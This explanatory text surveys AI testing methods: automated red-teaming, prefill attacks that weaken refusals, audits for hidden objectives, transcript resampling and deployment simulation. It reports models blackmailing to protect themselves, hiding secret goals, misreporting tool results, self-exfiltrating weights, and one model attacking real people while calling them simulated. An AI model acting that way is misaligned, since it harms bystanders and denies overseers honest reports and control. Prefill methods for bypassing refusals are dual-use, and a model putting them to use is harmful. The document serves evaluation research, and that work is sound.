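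Grader errors can also make an attack look effective. One method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* draws many samples and keeps those that a grader flags, so it collects the grader's mistakes along with any real failures. On one small model, this method had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after correcting for false alarms. Using several graders didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

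### Models that write the openings

Openings from web pages cover only the situations that people happened to write about. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a model to generate openings instead. They gave Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter base model, the start of a numbered list headed "List of questions to ask someone" and sampled 500,000 different questions. Gopher then answered each question after a prefix that presented it as a chatbot. A classifier labelled 3.7% of the replies, over 18,000, as offensive.

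The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model whenever a reply was offensive. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible" because the model was repeatedly exploiting one weakness. The earlier 3.7% is the rate of offensive replies to a broad set of questions, while the 40% mainly measures how well the search worked. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users would get an offensive reply.

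The method also found failures that nobody had written a test for. The chatbot gave out real hospital telephone numbers as its own, and in longer conversations, one offensive reply made later ones more likely.

Later researchers trained models specifically for this work. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) treats the search as a problem of inferring the opening from the behaviour:

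p(opening | behaviour) ∝ p(behaviour | opening) × p(opening)

The first factor on the right favours openings that produce the behaviour, and the second favours openings that someone might plausibly write. Training teaches the investigator to propose such openings directly. These investigators beat earlier methods at getting past refusals and also found false statements and other strange behaviour on request. But a language model checks whether each attempt succeeded, so an investigator may learn to produce texts that fool the checker.

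Automated auditors test a model over many turns, not just with a single opening. With Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, a tester writes a short instruction about what to investigate. An auditor model then creates a scenario and exchanges messages with the target, and it can normally go back and try another approach. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) allowed the auditor up to 30 turns per audit. Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 instructions and found cases of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse.

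These audits are useful for finding examples but don't reliably measure how often a behavior occurs, since the auditor chooses the situation and can retry. Results also depend heavily on the auditor. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports a harm score of 82 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with its own auditor, which operates real software, and 13 with Petri, which simulates it. Target models may also notice that a scenario is artificial. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this and 70 new scenarios. Anthropic has since released an add-on that runs audits with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software.

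### Forecasting rare behaviour

If a model behaves harmfully once in 1,000 tries on average, 1,000 independent tries have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of producing the harmful behavior at least once. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless texts has the same chance of producing at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless texts, so someone should always read the flagged text before reporting a rare failure.

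A large service will also show behaviour too rare for ordinary tests to catch. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such behaviour from small tests. They measured the probability that each query would produce a harmful output, even if that output never appeared in a sample. In most experiments they did this in one run of the network, by scoring a specific harmful text. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries.

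Suppose that, among 1,000 queries, the tenth most dangerous has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the output and the most dangerous has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −6 and −4. The second is two thirds of the first, and it describes a query ten times as rare. The forecast assumes that this pattern continues:

| Number of queries | Logarithm for the most dangerous query | Probability |
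|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in each test, using the scale −log(−log p), on which this pattern is a straight line. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, whatever the exact distribution of the other queries.

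In tests that used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

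If a forecast of 1 in 60 is accurate to within a factor of ten, the true value could be anywhere from 1 in 6 to 1 in 600. That is still useful to a developer who would otherwise know only that nothing went wrong in 1,000 tries. The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, but attackers change their queries when an attempt fails. The researchers also checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested, while large services receive billions.

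### The attitudes base models give AI characters

Openings can also show how a base model predicts an AI will behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether these predictions depend on how the training text describes AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One learned from ordinary text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

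In each question, the researchers told the model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation, such as designing its own successor, and offered two actions, one aligned with the developers' intentions and one that served the AI's own goals. They asked each of the 4,174 questions in eight formats, with the answers in both orders. They had generated synthetic documents about the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not for the questions drawn from textbooks.

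| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the strongest evidence that training text affects these choices, because the result carried over to questions without matching documents. The evidence that stories of bad AIs do harm is weaker. A model that ignored the situations would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to guessing. The added documents also made no difference on the textbook questions. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices on both sets of questions. The researchers could afford only one training run per condition, so they couldn't measure how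 much the results would vary by chance.

The models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose misaligned actions on 34% of the article questions, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs did so on 9%. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary one, so a base model's score doesn't reliably predict how it will compare with other models after post-training.

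A more basic objection is that a base model can play many characters, so it has no single speaker whose attitudes a test could measure. Tice and colleagues partly answer this by measuring the "alignment prior", which they define as the range of behaviour a base model draws on when it plays a particular character. Their result is therefore about the AI assistant character, which matters in practice because post-training starts from it.

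Even for one character, an average of 45% has at least two explanations. The model might predict that 45% of AI assistants are consistently untrustworthy, or that every assistant chooses badly 45% of the time. A tester could distinguish these by putting two decisions in the same text. After a misaligned first choice, the chance of another would be near 100% under the first explanation and still 45% under the second.

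### Base models and products

A harmful continuation from a base model shows what the model can write and how likely it is to write it after that opening. It doesn't show that a product has failed, because a product usually contains a post-trained model, has its own instructions, and may check requests and replies with separate filters.

Post-training alone can greatly change how hard a model is to attack. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people attack models of three sizes. Larger models were harder to attack if they had been trained on human feedback, but plain language models showed no such trend.

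Filters can reduce toxic output without changing the model. Welbl and colleagues sampled up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier rated as very unlikely to be toxic, or the one it rated least toxic if none passed. The share of harmless openings that produced at least one toxic result in 25 fell from 44% to 5%. For toxic openings, the share fell only from 87% to 31%, so filters may help least with the openings most likely to produce toxic text.

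To measure a product's failure rate, a tester has to send requests through the whole product and grade what reaches the user. For a base model with public weights, the unfiltered rate is more relevant, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without filters.

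## Starting the model's reply for it

A tester can write the first words of a post-trained model's reply (the prefill) and let the model continue from there, much as a red-teamer chooses the opening of a document for a base model.

### Why a few words can change the rest

Suppose an assistant replies in French 1% of the time. The word "Bien" begins half of its French replies and 0.1% of its English ones. In 100,000 replies, 500 French ones and 99 English ones would then begin with "Bien", so the chance that such a reply is in French is

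p(French | "Bien") = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

If a tester types "Bien" at the start of the reply, the model will continue in French about 83% of the time, just as it would if it had produced the word itself.

The 83% applies only to replies that start with this opening, and users still get French replies 1% of the time. To connect the two rates, the tester needs the probability of the opening, about 0.6%. Multiplying 0.6% by 83% gives 0.5%, the share of all replies that begin with "Bien" and are in French. Without a prefill, the tester would need about 167 samples on average to see "Bien" once. Longer openings can be far rarer. One with a log-probability of −30 would occur about once in 10 trillion replies, so the tester may learn little about ordinary use from what follows it.

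Most developers used prefills to control the format of a reply. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, written for models that still accepted prefills, recommends starting the reply with an opening brace when a program needs JSON, a structured data format. Text that begins with a brace rarely continues with an introduction, so Claude goes straight to the data. Starting the reply with a character's name in square brackets also helps Claude stay in that role during a long conversation.

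In the page's sample code, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the developer starts Claude's reply by writing that it has none but that, if it had to pick, "it would be green because". Claude can then give reasons for liking green, even though the developer chose the colour.

### How deep safety training reaches

Prefills can also weaken a model's refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traces this to safety training that mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

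Given 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", it gave harmful replies to 2.1%. The same opening reduced the rate for Gemma 7B's base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training could achieve a lot just by making those opening words likely.

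To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues paired each request with a harmful answer and compared the chat and base models at every token of it. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_chat(token) × ln [p_chat(token) / p_base(token)]

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the two models agree exactly, the divergence is zero. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the chat model gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. If the chat model gives 0.5 and 0.5 and the base model 0.45 and 0.55, it is only 0.005.

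The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. Safety training may not explain all of this pattern, because instruction-tuned models also differ from base models most at the start of ordinary replies. But once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model without safety training.

Training can end up changing only the start of a reply because, by the chain rule, making a harmful answer's first token very unlikely is enough to make the whole answer very unlikely. Human-written examples don't correct this, since people rarely write a reply that starts to help with something harmful and then refuses. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct it either, because it scores replies the model wrote itself, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning to penalise.

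Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples. In these "safety recovery examples", the reply starts with part of a harmful answer, then switches to a refusal, sometimes in mid-sentence. The loss counts only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful part. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the reply was an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it began with 1 to 100 harmful tokens. They also included harmless instructions, paired with answers the model had given before this training, to keep the rest of its behaviour the same.

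| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Harmful continuations before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, and the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. This experiment is better evidence for the explanation than the divergence alone, because the researchers changed the depth of the training and the behaviour changed with it. However, the tests went no deeper than 40 tokens and the training examples went to 100, so the results don't show what happens beyond the depth covered in training. Further training on harmful data could still undo the protection.

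Later work looked for remedies that work further into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's message into the middle of a reply. The model's internal state at those tokens separates harmful from harmless text much more clearly than its state at the last word it wrote, and the separation improves as the reply gets longer. The model apparently has the information needed to recognise a harmful reply, even when it keeps writing one.

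*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead divides the training into stages. On the paper's measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text, staged training averaged 9.0 at tokens 20 to 100 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training. Standard training still had some effect at those tokens, so "shallow" is a matter of degree.

### Prefills in audits for hidden behaviour

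If training can make a refusal depend on its first few words, it might do the same to a denial. Auditors looking for behaviour that a model has but doesn't disclose therefore use prefills to start the reply with something other than a denial.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tried this on models they had trained to use a secret while denying knowledge of it. Some gave hints about a secret word. Another followed instructions written in Base64, a simple encoding. Others gave advice suited to a man or a woman, though the user hadn't mentioned their gender. The researchers asked each model for its secret, sometimes with a prefill such as "My secret is:", and used a smaller model to guess the secret from the reply.

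The researchers also had the model write the user's next message. The software ended the string with the markers that open a user's turn, optionally followed by a few words such as "Yes, it's:". Training had taught the assistant character to keep the secret, but the user character might not have learned to.

| Method | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1% | 13% | 50% |
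| Prefill | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| Model writes the user's turn | 7% | 97% | 98% |

The middle column shows how close the best of five guesses came to the instruction. For gender, random guessing would score 50%. The methods failed on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language improved the results.

The gender result can't come from the opening alone. Cywiński and colleagues averaged over models trained on each gender, so if the opening had only made "female" a likely next word, the answer would have been right only half the time.

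### AuditBench

The smaller model in those tests was told in advance what kind of secret to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, making 56 models in all. The training against confession used prefills as well as questions, so the models had already been trained to resist the technique being tested.

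The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user turns or raw text completion, one request at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
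| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| User turns in batches | 53.2% |
| Raw text completion in batches | 58.0% |

The tools didn't help when the agent used them one request at a time. The agent often chose prefills that the target would probably have said anyway, and it never used raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In the batch versions, another model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs and returned all the results at once. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the methods are useful but agents need help using them. However, their design can't separate the value of prefilling from that of variety, because no condition gave the agent batches of ordinary questions.

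The gains also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. When the agent used raw text completion in batches, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, perhaps because completing raw text resembles that training. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a model with an accidental hidden behaviour would resemble.

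A continuation can help reveal a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't confess to it. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, which the agent rarely discovered through ordinary chat. When the model wrote batches of user messages, some came from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

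### Training a model to report its own objectives

An auditor who can retrain the model can train it to confess instead of writing the confession's first words. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes. Each of the 770 short training examples contains a school-level question, the model's correct or incorrect answer, and its truthful statement of whether that answer was right.

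They then gave the model tasks with a system prompt that set a secret objective and told the model to conceal it. In one task, the model had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly choosing American Airlines, even though that cost far more. Afterwards the researchers questioned the model and counted how many of three details about the objective it revealed.

The original GPT-4.1's replies revealed none of the details of its secret objective. The retrained model's replies revealed between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task, although its training examples had nothing to do with secret objectives. When the retrained model had no secret objective, its replies falsely reported one in at most 1% of trials.

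OpenAI's API didn't let the researchers write the start of GPT-4.1's reply (a prefill), so they edited an earlier assistant message to include an admission of a secret objective. This recovered 0% of the details. In a separate test, they used a prefill on Claude Sonnet 4, without retraining it, and recovered 100%. But Claude had revealed up to 40% without a prefill, so the two results don't show which method is better.

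After the retraining, the model followed the system prompt over conflicting user instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of its apparent honesty could therefore come from a weaker tendency to obey the instruction to keep quiet. The model could also read its objectives in the prompt, whereas a model might be unable to describe an objective it had picked up gradually in training.

### When the opening creates the confession

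The prefill for Claude Sonnet 4 said the model was trying to complete a secret objective and ended with "My secret objective is". A text continuer will probably name an objective at that point whether or not it has one, just as it will give reasons for liking green.

Li and colleagues tested how trustworthy such answers are by adding a decoy, an innocent objective that the model could mention under questioning. With the prefill, Claude mentioned the decoy in at least 94% of trials, often with invented details, and revealed 40% to 48% less of the true objective in three of the four tasks. The retrained GPT-4.1 mentioned the decoy in only 10% to 32% of trials. Repeating the question doesn't help detect Claude's false answers, because a false answer that appears nearly every time looks as reliable as a true one.

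An opening can reverse a preference that a model otherwise expresses consistently. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions on which a model made the same choice in all seven wordings. They then started the model's reasoning with an argument for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from that option in 48.6% of cases and ended up supporting it in the rest.

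Some models confess falsely without any prefill. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, questioned the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, from which the AuditBench models were made, about four of the benchmark's behaviours. Llama wrongly admitted to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

The formula from the French example shows why this matters. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain behaviour, and that a model with it would confess 30% of the time. A confession raises the auditor's estimate to only 14% if models without the behaviour falsely confess 20% of the time, but to 57% if they do so 2.5% of the time.

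### Controls for a leading opening

A tester can measure how much of a confession comes from the opening by changing the opening and keeping the question the same. A neutral opening, such as "I'd be happy to help with that", replaces the model's usual first words without suggesting an answer. An opening that asserts the opposite, such as "I have no secret objective, and my only aim is", tests whether the model continues any claim that appears to be its own. Wang and colleagues used pairs of opposing openings, one arguing for each model's own preference and one against it, and also checked whether the models detected the inserted text.

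The tester should try the same openings on a model known to lack the behaviour, ideally a copy of the tested model from before the suspected training. Developers usually have such a copy, but outsiders often don't. A different model is a weaker control, as the gap between Llama and Qwen shows.

For example, a tester might suspect that a travel assistant secretly promotes one airline. The table gives invented results for 100 replies to each opening.

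| Opening | Suspect admits a secret aim | Suspect names the airline | Control admits a secret aim | Control names the airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Asserts a secret aim | 97 | 58 | 95 | 1 |
| Denies a secret aim | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The suspect's 97 admissions are worthless as evidence, because the control produces 95. But the opening doesn't mention an airline, and the suspect names the airline 58 times while the control names it only once. Testers should therefore count specific details that the opening didn't supply, and choose those details before they read the replies.

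Even 58 replies could repeat a decoy or something the model has read about itself. The tester can easily check the claim by asking the assistant to book 100 ordinary trips, with no prefill, and counting how often it chooses that airline when a cheaper flight is available.

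## Restarting a model from the middle of a conversation or task

A prefill supplies the first words of one reply. A tester can also supply everything before that reply, including the questions, earlier answers, search and command results, and any reasoning the model has written. The model works only from that text, so the tester can stop a conversation or task at any point and restart it from there as many times as they like.

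To restart a model from the middle of a conversation or task, a tester takes a saved transcript and cuts it off just before the decision they want to study. They let the model continue from that point many times and count how often it makes the same decision. Then they change one thing in the transcript and repeat the test. Suppose a coding agent deleted a user's files after a command failed. It deletes them in 30 of 100 continuations of the original transcript, but in only 8 of 100 when the tester edits the transcript so that the command succeeded. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, so the failed command probably contributed to the decision.

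The count from the unedited transcript is also useful, because the original run shows only that the deletion happened once. A rate of 30% means it could easily happen again. A rate of 99% would mean the decision was almost settled by then, and the tester would need to restart from an earlier point to find out when the deletion became likely.

An edited transcript usually contains off-policy text, which looks like the model's own earlier output but was not written by the model. The model continues from an inserted sentence just as if it had written it, as with a prefill. Problems arise when the model would have been unlikely to write the inserted text at that point. Some companies also limit editing of transcripts that contain their models' reasoning, so outsiders can't run all of these tests.

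### Restarting from partial reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues edited partial reasoning by hand to test whether the reasoning affected a model's answer. In later studies, the model wrote the replacement text. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes restarting a model 100 times from just before each sentence of its reasoning and comparing the final answers. The new sentence often means the same as the old one, and then the comparison reveals little about whether the old one mattered. The main measure therefore counts only replacements with a different meaning. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

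A model may also return to a deleted idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They used a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. For each of four models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that had led to blackmail and restarted the model 100 times from each sentence.

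Removing sentences about the model's own survival usually took only one to four attempts and barely changed the outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes with and without them was about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome, 0.003 is roughly the difference between 50% and 54%. The sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more influence, though someone who read only one transcript might have concluded that the model blackmailed people to survive.

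Macar and colleagues also tested whether handwritten edits are a good substitute for the model's own text. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as ones expressing doubt or an ethical concern. Sentences written by people, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different run had little effect on the blackmail rate. The models often ignored the handwritten sentences or soon contradicted them. When the researchers instead sampled continuations from the model until one expressed the same idea, the effects were much larger, and some insertions eliminated blackmail. A tester who used only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the reasoning doesn't affect the decision.

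A tester can also move reasoning from one prompt to another. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning, and let the model finish it 100 times. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint had probably influenced many small steps, and no single sentence would have revealed its influence.

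### Replaying real conversations before a release

Developers can use the same method to predict how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this, under the name "deployment simulation":

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one after a user's message.
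2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover all of OpenAI's users. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest covered forms of dishonesty, such as falsely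 claiming to have finished a task.

For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. These cover only nine categories of disallowed content. Over three model releases, the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of that size.

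The difference between 12 and 7 comes from five cases in which only the simulation was right. If the two methods had been equally likely to win each case, one of them would have won all five about 6% of the time. Three of the five concerned extremist content, which the difficult prompts never elicited from any of the models, so those prompts couldn't show a change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

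The simulation also predicts how often a behaviour will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2, and found no overall improvement (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be.

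The table shows five of the forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting information as true against its own reasoning | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
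| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row would have been very useful, because it predicted that a form of dishonesty would triple. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would become much rarer, but it tripled, reaching about 21 times the forecast rate.

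To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This ruled out errors from using the wrong conversations, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect their sampling software, which differed from the real service's and which they have since replaced.

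The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, but the researchers finished them after the release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made the comparisons less favourable to their method. One was a typo that gave GPT-5.2's rate in the fourth row of the table as 74 instead of 267.7.

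The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has also had little testing. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, which introduced it. But this was the only important new form of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the period, and it was fairly common. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including it.

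The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model or what the model would do next. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

### Agents and simulated tools

Restarting an agent is harder, because its next step may depend on files or websites that have changed since the original task. Letting an untested model use real tools could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model invent the results of the agent's commands. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

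The tool simulator worked much better when the researchers gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time of the task, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to online services. They asked a judge model to pick the real continuation from pairs of real and simulated ones. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this information and 49.5% when it had all of it, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. Both the judge and the simulator were versions of GPT-5.4, so another judge might detect faults this one missed.

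OpenAI has since made these simulations part of its safety reports. The GPT-5.6 system card includes forecasts for both ChatGPT and internal use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misalignment as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A version with public conversations

Testers outside a company can't see its private conversations, but they can use public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with older OpenAI models, which people used for free in return for agreeing to publication. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models write a new last reply for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misaligned behavior with those from the real service.

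Most of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

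WildChat worked worst for the misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as misreporting tool results. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, which makes them poor starting points for testing long tasks.

Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing how sure the model was.

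They also had 15 models from four companies continue 10,000 of the conversations, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, they could compare the results with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This agreement is surprising because Petri tests for serious misconduct in invented scenarios, while WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. The researchers suggest that both methods may partly measure ordinary faults, such as inventing facts, so the agreement doesn't show that WildChat can predict serious misconduct.

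### Resuming an incident

Testers can also use restarts to investigate something that went wrong. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, describing them in its reasoning as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether the model would have stopped with better information.

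The task's full history was too long to fit in the prefix, so the software had periodically replaced it with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before a key step in the attack and replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was using the real internet.

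The researchers tested nine different numbers of additions, from 0 to 16, and ran 25 continuations for each. Another model simulated the results of every command, without internet access, so nothing the tested model did could affect anyone. Separately, the researchers gave the tested model the same summaries and asked whether continuing would harm a real person and whether continuing was allowed.

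With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules of the task. But the additions didn't change its behavior. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 samples, so its true rate was probably at least 89%. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples (exact binomial interval about 3% to 31%).

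A mistaken belief about the target doesn't seem to explain the attack, because the model kept attacking even when its answers about the target were right. The explicit instruction had a large effect, although such an instruction would normally come from the user or the system prompt rather than a summary. The rest of the summary still described an attack in progress, which may also have made the model more likely to continue it.

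Other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also continued the attack in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for calling the target simulated. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. For instance, it often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that an AI ran the project, although many human programmers keep such files. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this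 "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks encouraged it, but they lacked the training details needed to check.

### Continuing a transcript of misbehaviour

The incident gave the researchers a real record of serious misconduct. Such records are rare, so testers usually have to invent them. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying its own weights without permission. They cut off each transcript late in the misconduct, presented the earlier actions as the tested model's own, and let the model continue from there.

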